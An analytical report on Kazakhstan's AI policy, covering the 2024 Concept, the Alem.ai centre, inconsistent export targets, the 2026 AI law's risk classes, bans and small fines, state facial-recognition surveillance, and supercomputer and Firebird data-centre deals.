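# Kazakhstan's AI policy: the 2025 law, the Alem.ai centre and the bid to lead Central Asia

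## What Kazakhstan set out to do, and who is in charge

Kazakhstan's AI policy is a state programme to give the country its own rules, computing power, language models and trained people for artificial intelligence by 2029, and to make it Central Asia's leader in the field. In July 2024 the government adopted a national plan, the Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence for 2024–2029 (the Concept). An AI ministry followed in September 2025, and the region's first AI law took effect in January 2026. The state has also opened an AI centre in Astana, the capital, launched a supercomputer and backed language models for Kazakh.

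Kazakhstan has about 20 million people and is roughly the size of Western Europe. It borders Russia to the north and China to the east. Its economy depends heavily on oil, gas, coal, uranium and metals. Kazakh and Russian are both in everyday use. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in office since 2019, holds power and sets policy through annual addresses and decrees. Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov and the cabinet carry it out.

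Kazakhstan already had good online public services when it began its AI programme. In an interview for The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's AI Strategy* (2026), Zhaslan Madiyev, the minister in charge of AI, said that more than 90% of public services are available online and that about 40 kinds of personal document exist in digital form with full legal force. Banks can build government services into their own apps, so people can re-register a car in the same app they use to pay their bills. The United Nations' e-government index, an outside measure, ranks Kazakhstan 24th in the world, which supports the general picture. Such measures are scarce because most of the published detail about the programme comes from the government or from media that repeat its announcements.

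### The Concept of 2024

Tokayev ordered the plan at an extended cabinet meeting on 7 February 2024, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Concept for Artificial Intelligence Development for 2024-2029 adopted by Government*. The cabinet approved it on 24 July. The full text, also available in Japanese translation as the Government of Kazakhstan's *2024～2029年の人工知能（AI）開発コンセプト* (2024), begins by listing the government's weaknesses: a lack of vision, immature technology, poor infrastructure, a low capacity to innovate and too few skilled people. Ministries had plenty of data, and 93 state information systems fed a single store called Smart Data Ukimet, but only 2% of science-sector data was digital.

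Computing power was worse. The working supercomputers at universities and institutes ran at 10 to 25 teraflops (trillions of operations a second). The government estimated that it needed four more machines, with a combined 128 petaflops, for a first small Kazakh language model. That is about 5,000 times the speed of the fastest existing machine. The two figures probably count arithmetic at different levels of precision, so the true gap was smaller, though still very large.

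Against this background the government set itself eight targets, with a number for each year.

| Target | 2025 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets collected (running total) | 40 | 120 |
| AI products built on the national AI platform | 5 | 25 |
| Universities and colleges with AI courses | 20% | 60% |
| Public awareness of AI products | 20% | 60% |
| Articles in academic journals | 50 | 200 |
| Patents | 3 | 20 |
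| "Successful" firms among AI start-ups | 5% | 25% |
| AI products in use in the real economy | 5 | 25 |

These numbers are modest, and some are hard to check. The Concept defines a "successful" start-up as one with a high market value but sets no threshold, so officials can raise or lower the percentage through the threshold they choose. The product count is similarly flawed because a chatbot for one office counts the same as a control system for a refinery. The digital ministry must report progress to the government by 1 February each year, but the resolution does not require it to publish the reports.

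The attached action plan is easier to hold the government to because it has dates. It called for a Kazakh language model by December 2024, a supercomputer by July 2025, an AI centre in the last quarter of 2025 and an AI law by December 2025. The state met all four deadlines. A second phase of the supercomputer is due in December 2026.

The plan also adopts a principle of "technology first, regulation afterwards", on the grounds that light rules give a country a technical advantage and lawmakers can react when ethical conflicts appear. Unexpectedly for a plan of this kind, it also calls for the digital ministry, the defence ministry, the planning agency and the National Security Committee (the state security service) to draw up a yearly action plan on the risks of creating artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability. The government's published summaries of its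 2026 strategy and action plan do not mention this yearly requirement.

### From the September 2025 address to the June 2026 decree

President Tokayev made AI a higher priority in his annual address on 8 September 2025, titled "Kazakhstan in the Era of Artificial Intelligence", and called for a fully digital country within three years. The government's plan for carrying out the address turned the existing digital ministry into the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, gave its head the rank of deputy prime minister, and moved responsibility for innovation to the science ministry. Madiyev, who ran the old ministry, now runs the new one. His promotion may matter more than the ministry's new name, since most of the programme depends on other ministries handing over data and changing how they work, and the Concept lists poor coordination between ministries as a risk.

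The Jamestown Foundation's *Kazakhstan Prioritizes Development of Technological Innovation*, one of the few outside analyses, focuses more on commerce. The paper, from a Washington research institute, describes the ministry and a new digital-asset fund as parts of a larger plan to promote Alatau, a new city that the government hopes will attract foreign investment in cryptocurrency and AI.

In a December 2024 speech reported in Tengrinews' *'Bring it to every citizen of Kazakhstan'*, President Tokayev also told the government to create an AI Development Council with leading international experts. The council first met in Astana on 1 October 2025. That meeting dealt with education and human capital and produced the decision to found an AI research university, according to Tengrinews' *President Tokayev announces the launch of Alem.ai*. A "Digital Headquarters" under the prime minister handles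 day-to-day coordination, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Digital Kazakhstan*.

The main document now is a decree that Tokayev signed on 9 June 2026. The government's Russian-language newspaper, Казахстанская правда, published it the next day as *Указ Президента Республики Казахстан* (2026). The decree approves a strategy, "Digital Qazaqstan", for large-scale digitalisation and the "total" introduction of AI by 2029, but creates no new rules for AI companies. Tokayev assigned roles only within the executive. He gave the government three months to write an action plan, made the heads of state bodies personally responsible for reaching the key indicators, and put the Presidential Administration in charge of checking.

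The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan has adopted the National Strategy "Digital Qazaqstan" until 2029*, the ministry's account of the strategy, is much more ambitious than the Concept. AI and digitalisation of industry, mining, logistics and energy are supposed to add an average of 1.5 percentage points a year to GDP by the end of 2029. Investment is to reach $10.5 billion to $16.5 billion over three years, much of it presumably for Data Center Valley, a planned data-centre campus. The ministry does not show how it arrived at the growth figure, which would be very large for any economy.

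The government's tone about who decides has also changed. In the Concept, it promised that AI would complement people and that a human would always have authority over the system and be able to correct it. Two years later, the ministry describes moving government decisions to data analysis, "minimizing the human factor and eliminating managerial errors". This may be only promotional language, but the two statements are hard to reconcile, and officials following the second would build different systems from those following the first.

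The government approved the action plan in August 2026, within the three months. Most of the targets in the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Government approves Action Plan to implement Digital Qazaqstan National Strategy through 2029* concern ordinary digitalisation, such as digital monitoring of 70% of fuel and energy assets and public services delivered in half the time. On 6 October Bektenov reviewed progress with the cabinet. The official text, in Номад's *В Правительстве рассмотрели исполнение поручений Президента по реализации мероприятий стратегии Digital Qazaqstan* (2026), consists mostly of new orders. Four months after the decree, the industry ministry still had to decide which factories should adopt domestic digital tools first, and it got two months to list them. The energy ministry got until the end of 2028 to have digital twins (working computer models) running for twelve main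 oil and gas fields.

### Alem.ai, and what goes on inside it

The policy's most visible product is Alem.ai, the International Artificial Intelligence Center. It occupies the Nur Alem sphere in Astana, which the city built for the EXPO 2017 world fair and then used as an exhibition centre. The ministry presented the centre's design in the Government of Kazakhstan's *The International Artificial Intelligence Center will open in Astana* (2024): eight floors and 20,000 square metres, with schools at the bottom, start-ups and laboratories above them, and a government "situation center" on top.

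The Concept made the digital ministry and Astana Hub, a government-backed technology park, jointly responsible for launching the centre. The Alem.ai Foundation runs one of the schools inside it. Neither the ministry's plan nor Astana Hub's long description of the centre gives a budget or names a funder for the centre as a whole.

Tokayev launched Alem.ai in October 2025 at the Digital Bridge technology forum, calling it "a factory of ideas and innovation". In spring 2026 he returned to inaugurate the children's school, an Astana "smart city" system from the company Presight, and a network of AI schools in 14 regions. He launched the regional schools by video link, and Astana Hub said their campuses were still being prepared. Alem.ai opened to the general public on 28 April 2026, more than six months after the first ceremony.

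What had the centre produced by then? Astana Hub's numbers from that spring are the best guide, though they are the operator's own.

- **Tomorrow School**, a free school for adults in which students learn from each other through projects, had received 21,618 applications. It had 418 students on its main course in Astana, or about one for every 50 applications.
- **TUMO Astana**, which teaches programming, animation and similar subjects to 12- to 18-year-olds, had 1,300 pupils. The centre has room for 5,000 schoolchildren.
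- **AI'preneurs**, a training programme for founders, had launched 35 AI start-ups since 2024 from more than 1,400 applications. The strategy for the centre foresees up to 100 a year.

The start-up figure needs some care because it counts launches, which are an early stage. In the programme's first round, participants created 21 start-ups, of which nine finished the course and seven received seed money. Still, these are real activities with students, and two of the three began before the building opened, including Tomorrow School, which dates from October 2024. Alem.ai partly served to bring existing Astana Hub programmes into one building.

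The AI Research University is at an earlier stage. Science minister Sayasat Nurbek presented the idea during the spring visit. The university is to be housed in Alem.ai and to start teaching on 1 September 2026. Its students are to have access to the state supercomputer, Alem.Cloud, and to a state language model. Astana Hub's description doesn't include the number of places, a staff list or a budget.

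### The $5 billion target

In December 2024 the ministry said that Alem.ai would raise exports of Kazakh AI products to $5 billion by 2029. This is the programme's most quoted number, but it does not fit the government's other figures. In July 2024 the same ministry had set $5 billion as the goal for IT exports of every kind, alongside a goal of training five million people in AI skills, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan's readiness to introduce AI into economic structures is assessed as high*. The Concept, also from July 2024, has figures far below both. More recently Madiyev has talked of $2 billion in IT exports, compared with $1.1 billion in 2025, according to *Казахстан планирует увеличить экспорт IT-услуг до 2 миллиардов долларов* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ.

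| Date | Source | Export goal for 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Ministry targets (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan) | $5 billion, all IT |
| July 2024 | The Concept (Government of Kazakhstan) | $1.8 billion, of which AI products $180 million |
| December 2024 | Plan for Alem.ai (Government of Kazakhstan) | $5 billion, AI only |
| June 2026 | Summary of Digital Qazaqstan (Government of Kazakhstan) | IT exports at least doubled |
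| August 2026 | Action plan (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan) | IT exports up by at least 50% |
| October 2026 | Madiyev (ПРАЙМ) | $2 billion, all IT |

The Concept labels its $1.8 billion as "AI services", but this must mean IT in general, because its figure for 2024 was $700 million, close to the $690.7 million in total IT exports that The Times of Central Asia reported for that year. If so, the cabinet was planning for $180 million from AI products in 2029, and the ministry that wrote the plan announced nearly 28 times as much before the year was out. Most likely, someone mistakenly applied the IT goal to AI. The increase may have been deliberate, but then one would expect the ministry to explain it.

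Even for IT as a whole, $5 billion looks out of reach, because exports would have to grow by about 46% a year from 2025 and have lately been growing at about 30%. The $2 billion goal is too low, since growth of 16% a year would be enough to meet it. The government has replaced a target it would almost certainly have missed with one it can meet even if growth halves. It has also lowered its target for "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. In its 2024 list, the ministry wanted five by 2029, but the goal is now three, according to Forbes.kz's *Казахстан намерен вырастить три IT-единорога к 2029 году* (2026).

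### The claim to lead Central Asia

The ministry says that Kazakhstan ranks first in the region on the government AI readiness index from Oxford Insights, a British research company. That lead is recent. Kazakhstan ranked 72nd in the world in the 2023 edition. In the 2024 edition, published the year it adopted the Concept, it dropped to 76th and fell behind Uzbekistan, which ranked 70th.

Madiyev explained in July 2024 that the index's "vision" score depends on whether a country has AI strategy documents. A government can therefore improve its position by publishing a plan, before anyone has built or used anything. Readiness is useful to measure, but it is weak evidence of leadership.

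Uzbekistan is Kazakhstan's main rival. It has nearly twice the population and in October 2024 adopted its own AI strategy to 2030. It aims for $1.5 billion in AI-based software and services and a place in the top 50 of the same Oxford Insights index. The dollar target covers all output, so it is not directly comparable with Kazakhstan's export figures. Kazakhstan has a clearer advantage in digital government, where the UN's 2024 survey ranked it 24th and Uzbekistan 63rd. It was also the first country in the region to pass an AI law. Kazakhstan seems to be ahead in public services and legislation, but the rankings are little help in comparing the two countries' AI industries.

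Tajikistan, much poorer than either, has competed through diplomacy. It adopted a national AI strategy in 2022, two years before the Concept. In July 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Tajik resolution on AI and sustainable development in Central Asia, which supports a regional AI centre in Dushanbe, the Tajik capital. Kazakhstan joined that consensus. A General Assembly resolution brings no budget or computers, and Alem.ai is far ahead in practical terms, with a building and students. But Dushanbe has a UN text supporting its regional role, and Astana does not.

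Kazakhstan's own AI diplomacy relies more on the president and on events. Tokayev called in July 2026 for an international platform on AI regulation, and Astana hosted the AI & Digital Bridge forum on 1–3 October. Madiyev has also looked beyond Central Asia, an ambition Orda.kz reported under the headline *Kazakhstan's AI to Be Implemented Throughout Turkic World*. These efforts could amount to leadership only if other governments adopted Kazakh systems, sent students to Astana or joined the platform. Outsiders can count such commitments, which would be better evidence of leadership than an index ranking.

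## What the AI law requires, and what it leaves to the state

Kazakhstan's AI law took effect on 18 January 2026. In *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), lawyers at the Kazakh firm AEQUITAS, call it the first of its kind in the Eurasian Economic Union, the trade bloc around Russia. The law has only 31 articles (Republic of Kazakhstan, *On Artificial Intelligence*, 2025, unofficial English translation). It places most duties on the "owner or holder" of a system, the person who owns or lawfully controls it.

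A bank's credit-scoring model is a useful test case. It uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate how likely they are to repay. The bank refuses the loan if the score is below a certain level.

### One credit-scoring model under the law

The bank must first decide whether its model counts as AI. The law defines AI as the ability to imitate human cognitive functions with results as good as a person's or better, and an AI model as software that can adapt to changing conditions and learn from experience. A machine-learning model that the bank retrains on new loans meets these definitions. An old scorecard that gives fixed points for income and age probably doesn't, although it may reject the same people. The AI ministry is responsible for setting the criteria for what counts. It issued them on 1 April 2026, according to *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI rules run by the international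 law firm White & Case, so owners had only the law's definitions to guide them for the first ten weeks.

Next the bank classifies the model by risk. Article 17 sets out three classes, based on what would happen if the system broke down or stopped. A minimal-risk system could stop with little effect on its users. Stopping a medium-risk system could make users less efficient or cause moral harm or material damage. Stopping a high-risk system could cause an emergency or seriously harm defence, the economy, infrastructure, users or human life. If the scoring model went down, loan officers would have to read the applications themselves and the bank would lose some business, so most banks would choose medium, though a very large lender might have to choose high.

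This is an odd test for a credit model, because the main danger is that the model runs smoothly while turning down people from one region or ethnic group who would have repaid. A court might stretch "disruption" to cover wrong results, but a model that does what the bank built it to do is not disrupted in the ordinary sense. The European Union's AI Act avoids this problem by listing high-risk uses, which include scoring individuals' creditworthiness because of what a score can do to a person. In Kazakhstan the bank also makes the choice alone, as the AI law has no step at which the ministry confirms it.

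Classification by autonomy is simpler. In a low-autonomy system, a person always makes the final choice. A medium-autonomy system decides for itself, but people can correct or cancel the decision. In a high-autonomy system, they cannot. A bank that refuses people automatically but lets staff reverse the decision seems to have a medium-autonomy system. The customer's choice whether to take the loan probably doesn't make the system low-autonomy. A legal analysis on Chambers, a site that ranks lawyers and publishes their articles, rejects the same argument when online shops make it about product recommendations, because the person in the definition is someone on the owner's side and no employee checks each recommendation before the customer sees it.

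The label has little effect under the AI law itself, which gives special treatment only to highly autonomous systems and leaves the details to other laws. An earlier, stricter draft banned fully autonomous systems, according to Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI*.

Whatever the class, Article 17 forbids anyone to create or run a system in Kazakhstan that can do any of seven things:

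- manipulate people so that they cannot make an informed decision, or push them into a harmful one;
- exploit a person's age, disability, social status or other vulnerability to cause harm;
- assess and classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or their known, assumed or predicted personal characteristics, except where other laws provide for it;
- collect and process personal data in breach of the personal data law;
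- use biometric data to infer race, political views, religion and the like in order to discriminate;
- determine a person's emotions without consent, except where other laws provide for it;
- create and distribute results that Kazakh law prohibits.

The third item, the ban on social scoring, would also cover credit scoring if read literally. The European ban applies only where the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment. The Kazakh ban has no such condition, so the bank needs another law that allows it to score people. Legislation on banking and credit histories presumably does that, but the bank's lawyers should find the clause before launch.

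Only one of the seven bans deals directly with discrimination, and it is limited to biometric data. Article 6 sets out a wider, general principle against discrimination by origin, gender, race, language, place of residence and "property status", among other grounds. Every credit model treats people differently according to what they own and earn, so legislators must have meant unjustified differences, but they did not define which differences are unjustified.

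Under Articles 15 and 18 the bank must then manage risk for as long as it uses the model. It must identify known and foreseeable risks, assess them under both normal use and likely misuse, take measures against them and update this work at least once a year. For a lender this should include checking whether refusal rates differ between groups that repay equally well, though the law does not require it. If the bank finds a risk that the model will do one of the seven forbidden things, it must act at once and, if necessary, shut the model down. It must also protect the system from intrusion, support its users and keep documents. The amount of paperwork depends on the system's effect on people's rights and public order, a much better measure than disruption, but unfortunately Parliament did not use it for the risk classes too.

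The bank must tell users that it provides the service with AI. Article 21 also requires labels on synthetic results, which the law limits to content that imitates a person's appearance, voice or behaviour, or shows events that did not happen. An advert with a computer-generated copy of a real presenter therefore needs a machine-readable mark and a noticeable warning, while a credit score needs neither. Many summaries make this duty sound broader. The law firm Unicase, for example, describes it as covering any image, video, audio recording or text that someone creates or changes with AI.

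Copyright hardly affects this bank, which trains its model on its own loan records, but Article 23 would apply if it added news articles about business borrowers. The article lets developers train on a work unless the author or rights holder has forbidden it in machine-readable form. A writer whose work appears on someone else's website may have no way to attach such a notice. The ministry approved rules for these notices on 15 April 2026.

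### What a refused applicant can do

The AI law is weakest in protecting people whose applications an AI system rejects. It gives rights to "users", defined as those who use the system for a task. A customer who applies through a bank's app may qualify, but one who applies at a branch may not, because the clerk who enters the details is the one using the system.

This gap arose while the bill was in Parliament. In its review of the draft, the Institute of Parliamentarism quoted a clause that gave "every individual" subject to an AI decision the right to learn how the process works and how to object. The final text gives that right to "the user, in relation to whom decisions are made". Users can also ask what data lay behind a decision, but only to the extent allowed by the user agreement, which the bank writes.

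Two other laws help more. Tokayev signed the first, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), on the same day as the AI law. It changed the personal data law so that a company may not use fully automated processing to create, change or end a person's rights unless the person consents or a law allows it. The company must explain the process, accept objections and consider them within three working days. A bank can get consent with a box on the application form, so the deadline is probably more useful than the consent requirement.

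The second is the Digital Code, a general law on digital rights and systems in force since July 2026. As White & Case explain, the Code entitles people to know that an algorithm made a decision, to be told the main factors behind it and to demand a review involving an authorised specialist. It also bans discrimination in algorithmic decisions, whatever the risk class.

These rights to explanation and review apply only when no person took part in the decision, which leaves a loophole. If a clerk has to click "confirm" under each score, the bank can argue that a human approved the result, even if the clerk never disagrees with the model. Much will depend on whether regulators and courts accept such a click as human participation. According to El.kz, the AI ministry presents the Code as a balance between innovation, AI use and citizens' rights.

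### Small fines, and a large gap above them

Article 641-1 of the Code of Administrative Offences contains two offences, and only owners and holders can commit them. One is failing to inform users about synthetic results that may mislead them. The other is failing to manage the risks of a high-risk system, where this leads to harm to health or well-being, prohibited or false information, discrimination or other violations of human rights. White & Case give these fines, converted at about 500 tenge to the dollar:

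| Owner or holder | First offence | Repeat within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 15 MCI ($130) | 30 MCI ($260) |
| Small business or non-profit | 20 MCI ($173) | 50 MCI ($433) |
| Medium-sized business | 30 MCI ($260) | 70 MCI ($606) |
| Large business | 100 MCI ($865) | 200 MCI ($1,730) |

Kazakhstan sets fines in multiples of the monthly calculation index (MCI), which is worth 4,325 tenge in 2026. A fine of $1,730 is too small to worry a bank. But a repeat offence also brings suspension or prohibition of the system, and losing the ability to score applicants for a month would disrupt a lender's business.

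The second offence covers only high-risk systems, and this limit matters more than the size of the fines. Ulitin omits it in *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*, while EY (2025), the accounting firm, includes it. The draft that the Institute of Parliamentarism reviewed covered AI systems in general. Under the current law, a bank that classifies its own model as medium-risk cannot be fined for this offence, however many people the model wrongly refuses, unless someone can show that the classification was wrong. Article 641-1 sets no fine for a wrong classification. It also sets none for running a system with a forbidden function, although other offences, such as those on personal data, may cover some of these cases.

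Responsibility is even harder to assign if the bank bought its model. The law recognises owners, holders and users but does not define a role for developers. Khamidullina and Greshnikov point out that this blurs the distinction between a foreign supplier such as OpenAI, the local company that installs the system and the Kazakh business that runs it. In their credit example, a customer challenges a refusal based on bad data, and the outcome depends on whether the supplier trained the model properly and whether the bank could check it. They expect courts to apply the ordinary rules for damages, under which they think it is "virtually impossible" to prove that a particular programmer or owner was at fault.

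The Institute of Parliamentarism had proposed a partial solution, in a sentence that Parliament left out of the law. It would have made whoever uses, introduces or distributes a foreign system in Kazakhstan responsible for its results, since a Kazakh law is hard to enforce against a company abroad.

Enforcement of the AI law has barely begun. In June 2026, Khamidullina and Greshnikov contrasted court practice on AI with the well-developed practice on personal data, where courts often hold companies liable. For now, a careless bank faces more legal risk under the data law than under the AI law.

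There are reasonable arguments for keeping the law light, but they don't justify defining risk by disruption. Kazakhstan is a small market, and foreign suppliers facing heavy duties could stay away. Small firms would struggle to pay for audits and lawyers. Khamidullina and Greshnikov argue that clear rules attract investors, and they approve of the decision not to demand source code. The light approach also fits the Concept's principle of technology first and regulation afterwards, and Parliament can raise a fine much faster than a country can rebuild an industry it has driven out. Parliament could keep the small fines and self-classification and still count a system as high-risk when it makes serious decisions about people. Only the owners of those systems would bear the extra cost.

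### Faces, cameras and the exceptions

Since 12 July 2026, banks and other financial firms have had to verify their clients through the state biometric database, according to El.kz's *Kazakhstan to ban mobile banking access without biometrics* (2026). The regulator cites fraud, saying that older ways of checking identity create too many risks for customers.

Legislators have tightened the protection of such data at the same time. Morgan Lewis' *Republic of Kazakhstan Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the new definition of personal data centres on identifiers. A guide on Astana Hub's site lists these identifiers, including a picture of the face and the "biometric vector", the set of numbers that a recognition program calculates from that picture. In June, Tokayev signed a law with further amendments, most of which took effect on 25 August, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The constitution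 adopted in March 2026 also protects personal data, according to The Caspian Post's *New Kazakhstan Constitution Guarantees Protection of Personal Data*.

These rules restrict companies much more than they restrict the police. The AI law has no general exemption for state bodies, so in principle the owner of a police system has the same duties as a bank. But the bans on social scoring and on reading emotions without consent do not apply where another law provides otherwise, so parliament can authorise either practice by an ordinary statute. This possibility is not evidence that the police do either.

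The AI law also contains no ban on recognising faces in public. Under the companion law, anyone using technology to identify people in public places without their consent may do so only to protect the constitutional order, public order, rights and freedoms, public health or morals. A shop that wants to recognise its customers for marketing will need their consent. For the police, "public order" covers most of what they do, and the clause does not require a court order, a suspected crime or a time limit. The Digital Code adds that the state may limit digital rights only as far as necessary for much the same aims, which gives lawyers grounds to challenge police use if a court is willing to consider the argument.

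Kazakhstan already had more than 1.3 million cameras installed when The Times of Central Asia covered the launch of the national video monitoring system, and 310,000 of them fed police control rooms and duty stations. According to its report, the system is meant to recognise faces and number plates in real time and to detect fights, abandoned objects and large gatherings, which would include protests.

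Astana is building the most ambitious local version with Presight, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. The Astana Times' *Astana Advances Smart City Initiative with AI-Powered Surveillance, Digital Twin Technology* describes a plan to connect over 100,000 cameras to software that looks for threats as they happen. A later progress report, The Astana Times' *Astana Advances Smart City Project to Strengthen Public Safety*, put the number of cameras already linked to the police operations centre at over 22,000.

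A city "situation center" is to combine more than 15 city and national systems, including video, transport, health care and education, according to El.kz. The personal data law limits the use of data to specific purposes set in advance. Bringing medical, school and video records together will make that rule harder to uphold, and how much harder depends on whether operators see named individuals or only totals.

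The national camera programme, Safe City, reportedly helped police find and detain more than 500 wanted people between June 2024 and June 2025, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford. At the 2024 World Nomad Games in Astana, it contributed to 76 arrests and helped to locate missing people. These are real benefits, though modest for a network of this size. Nobody can work out the harm without knowing how many people police stopped because of a false match.

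Critics worry mainly about what happens to the data. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, reports concern about how the government will use the data it collects through systems such as Sergek, which began as part of Astana's smart-city project and has since spread. Critics also object that face recognition at schools creates a large biometric database of children, whose faces would remain largely the same for decades after a leak. Supporters say face recognition keeps strangers out of schools.

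The use of Chinese equipment is another concern. Sergek's technical partner in major cities is the Chinese company Dahua, and Almaty has used cameras from Dahua's Chinese competitor Hikvision, according to bne IntelliNews' *Is Kazakhstan building a digital utopia, or a China-style surveillance state?*. Presight's arrival in Astana makes the country less dependent on Chinese firms for software, but does not limit what the police may do with the pictures.

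Critics ask who can search the records, how long the state keeps them and who oversees this. Officials mostly respond that the systems are useful, which may be true but doesn't answer those questions. Madiyev has called the national network a tool for monitoring public safety around the clock, and Astana's mayor, Zhenis Kassymbek, promised "efficiency, safety and quality of life" in a statement carried by Emirates7.

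Tokayev has also signed an amendment banning clothing that interferes with facial recognition in public places, the Blavatnik School of Government notes, which makes the cameras harder to avoid. The ban has exceptions for medical and professional reasons but not for religious ones, though most people in Kazakhstan are Muslim. It therefore also restricts religious dress for women who cover their faces.

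The AI law does provide for an audit that could answer some of the critics. Under Articles 19 and 20, government agencies publish lists of "trusted" high-risk systems, and an owner who wants a system listed must first have it audited, including for the seven forbidden functions. A citywide police network should easily count as high-risk, because its failure would threaten security. But the audit is required only of owners who apply, and no article obliges the police or the city of Astana to apply.

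## Obtaining AI chips, and keeping restricted chips from Russia

The best GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI models) come mostly from the American company Nvidia, and the US government controls their export to countries such as Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan already has a modest number of them. Alem.Cloud, the state supercomputer in Astana, contains 496 Nvidia H200 GPUs, according to *National Supercomputer*, a page by National Information Technologies, the state company that runs the supercomputer.

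### What is already running

Published figures for Alem.Cloud's speed differ about a hundredfold. The news site ForkLog, writing some months after the July 2025 launch, which Tokayev attended, put it at up to 2 exaflops, or two million trillion operations a second. In November 2025 the machine placed 86th in the TOP500, a world ranking of supercomputers, as the AI ministry announced in the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 100 supercomputers in the world*. The TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on Linpack, a test that involves solving a very large set of equations, and Alem.Cloud scored 20.48 petaflops.

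Both figures can be right because they measure different kinds of arithmetic. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which provide the precision that physics and engineering need. AI models can use much less precise numbers, often only 8 bits long (a format called FP8), and a GPU can do many more of those calculations each second. The 2-exaflop figure is also a theoretical maximum. Nvidia rates an H200 at just under 4 petaflops in FP8, so 496 of them make nearly 2 exaflops, but that rating assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. Without that assumption, the maximum is about 1 exaflop.

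Kazakhtelecom, the national telecoms company, advertised its own commercial H200 cluster at 56.4 petaflops, according to Orda.kz's *Commercial AI Factory*. That figure is nearly three times Alem.Cloud's Linpack score, but the two aren't directly comparable because Kazakhtelecom was counting in 16-bit arithmetic. At Nvidia's ratings, about 57 GPUs would be enough to reach 56.4 petaflops.

By the 2026 list, Alem.Cloud had fallen to 104th. A second state cluster, Al-Farabium, was 122nd with 17.93 petaflops, according to National Information Technologies. The Concept scheduled the second phase of the supercomputer for December 2026. If the government counts Al-Farabium as that phase, it has met the deadline early. Together the two machines reach 38 petaflops on Linpack, compared with the Concept's figure of 128, which may be for a lower precision. A third cluster is being prepared.

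The operator promises access to Alem.Cloud for "everyone": start-ups, universities, research centres and companies. Its description of the service gives no prices, rules for dividing up computing time or figures on use, so a start-up can't tell from it how long it would have to wait.

Kazakhtelecom has expanded and now has 400 H200 and 480 newer B300 GPUs in Astana and Almaty, according to ServerNews' *Казахстан расширит мощности ИИ ЦОД на чипах NVIDIA* (2026), a Russian trade-press report based on an Nvidia blog post. With Alem.Cloud, that makes about 1,400 GPUs, or perhaps 1,800 if Al-Farabium is separate from Kazakhtelecom's machines. This is enough to train useful national models, but it is a tiny fraction of the capacity the government wants to build at Ekibastuz.

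### The $10 billion deal

The Data Center Valley campus, which Tokayev announced in January 2026, is planned beside the big coal power stations of Ekibastuz, in the north-east. In June the government signed a package with Firebird, a US company that builds AI data centres. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Data Center Valley* puts the package's value at $10 billion. Madiyev promised a cluster of 100,000 GPUs and at least $3 billion a year in export revenue.

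The package consists of a cooperation agreement and a binding term sheet. The agreement, between the AI ministry and Firebird, includes a Firebird laboratory at Alem.ai. The term sheet, between Kazakhtelecom and Firebird, sets out the technical and organisational terms of the data-centre project. A term sheet fixes the main points of a deal before the parties write the full contracts.

The Next Web's *Kazakhstan signs a $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird* describes the $10 billion as a potential total. A first phase of about $5 billion, including a planned $1 billion from Kazakhtelecom, is firmer but still depends on financing, power and chips arriving on time. A week after the signing, the parties were still discussing how to spend the other $5 billion, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan and U.S. AI Companies Sign Agreements Worth $10 Billion* (2026). Bektenov nevertheless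 told parliament of "a $10 billion investment from Firebird alone".

Firebird's Kazakh subsidiary is to finance the computing equipment, while Kazakhtelecom handles power and cooling and Nvidia helps with design and chips, according to The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan, Firebird Ink $10 Billion AI Deal With Nvidia Support*. Satubaldina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Seeks Digital Leverage in AI Race*, instead attributes the $10 billion to Firebird and Nvidia together, which overstates Nvidia's part. In August Firebird announced that Nvidia intends to invest in it, according to NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region's Largest AI Factory in Armenia*. That would make Nvidia a part-owner of a customer, but only an indirect investor in Ekibastuz.

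### How many GPUs fit into 125 megawatts

Some reports give the first building's capacity as 50 megawatts (MW) and others as 125 MW, mostly because they describe different buildings. *Kazakhstan’s Data Center Valley Targets 1 GW Capacity by 2029* (Birbayeva, 2026) reports that the latest plan, from a government meeting on 6 November 2026, has three buildings.

| Building | Power, November plan | Opening, November plan | Earlier version |
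|---|---|---|---|
| First | 68 MW | April–June 2027 | 50 MW, June 2027 |
| Firebird's | 164 MW | July–September 2027 | 125 MW, first half of 2027 |
| Third | 72 MW | October–December 2027 | none given |

The increases from 50 to 68 and from 125 to 164 are both about a third. Probably the smaller figures count only the computers and the larger ones include cooling and other equipment. The date for Firebird's building has moved. In June, Bektenov promised 125 MW in the first half of 2027, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Data Center Valley Attracts Firebird and NVIDIA Partnership* (2026). By November, builders had finished 70% of the excavation for Firebird's building and were laying foundations at the first building.

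Firebird's site in Armenia gives a realistic figure for the power each GPU needs, about 2.4 kilowatts including networking and cooling. It runs 6,144 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs on 15 MW, according to Constantin (2026), in *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical*. A second planned site in Armenia would hold 75,000 of the newer VR200 GPUs on 125 MW, or only 1.7 kilowatts each.

| | At the running site's 2.4 kW per GPU | At the planned site's 1.7 kW per GPU |
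|---|---|---|
| GPUs on 125 MW | 51,000 | 75,000 |
| GPUs on 164 MW | 67,000 | 98,000 |
| Power for 100,000 GPUs | 244 MW | 167 MW |

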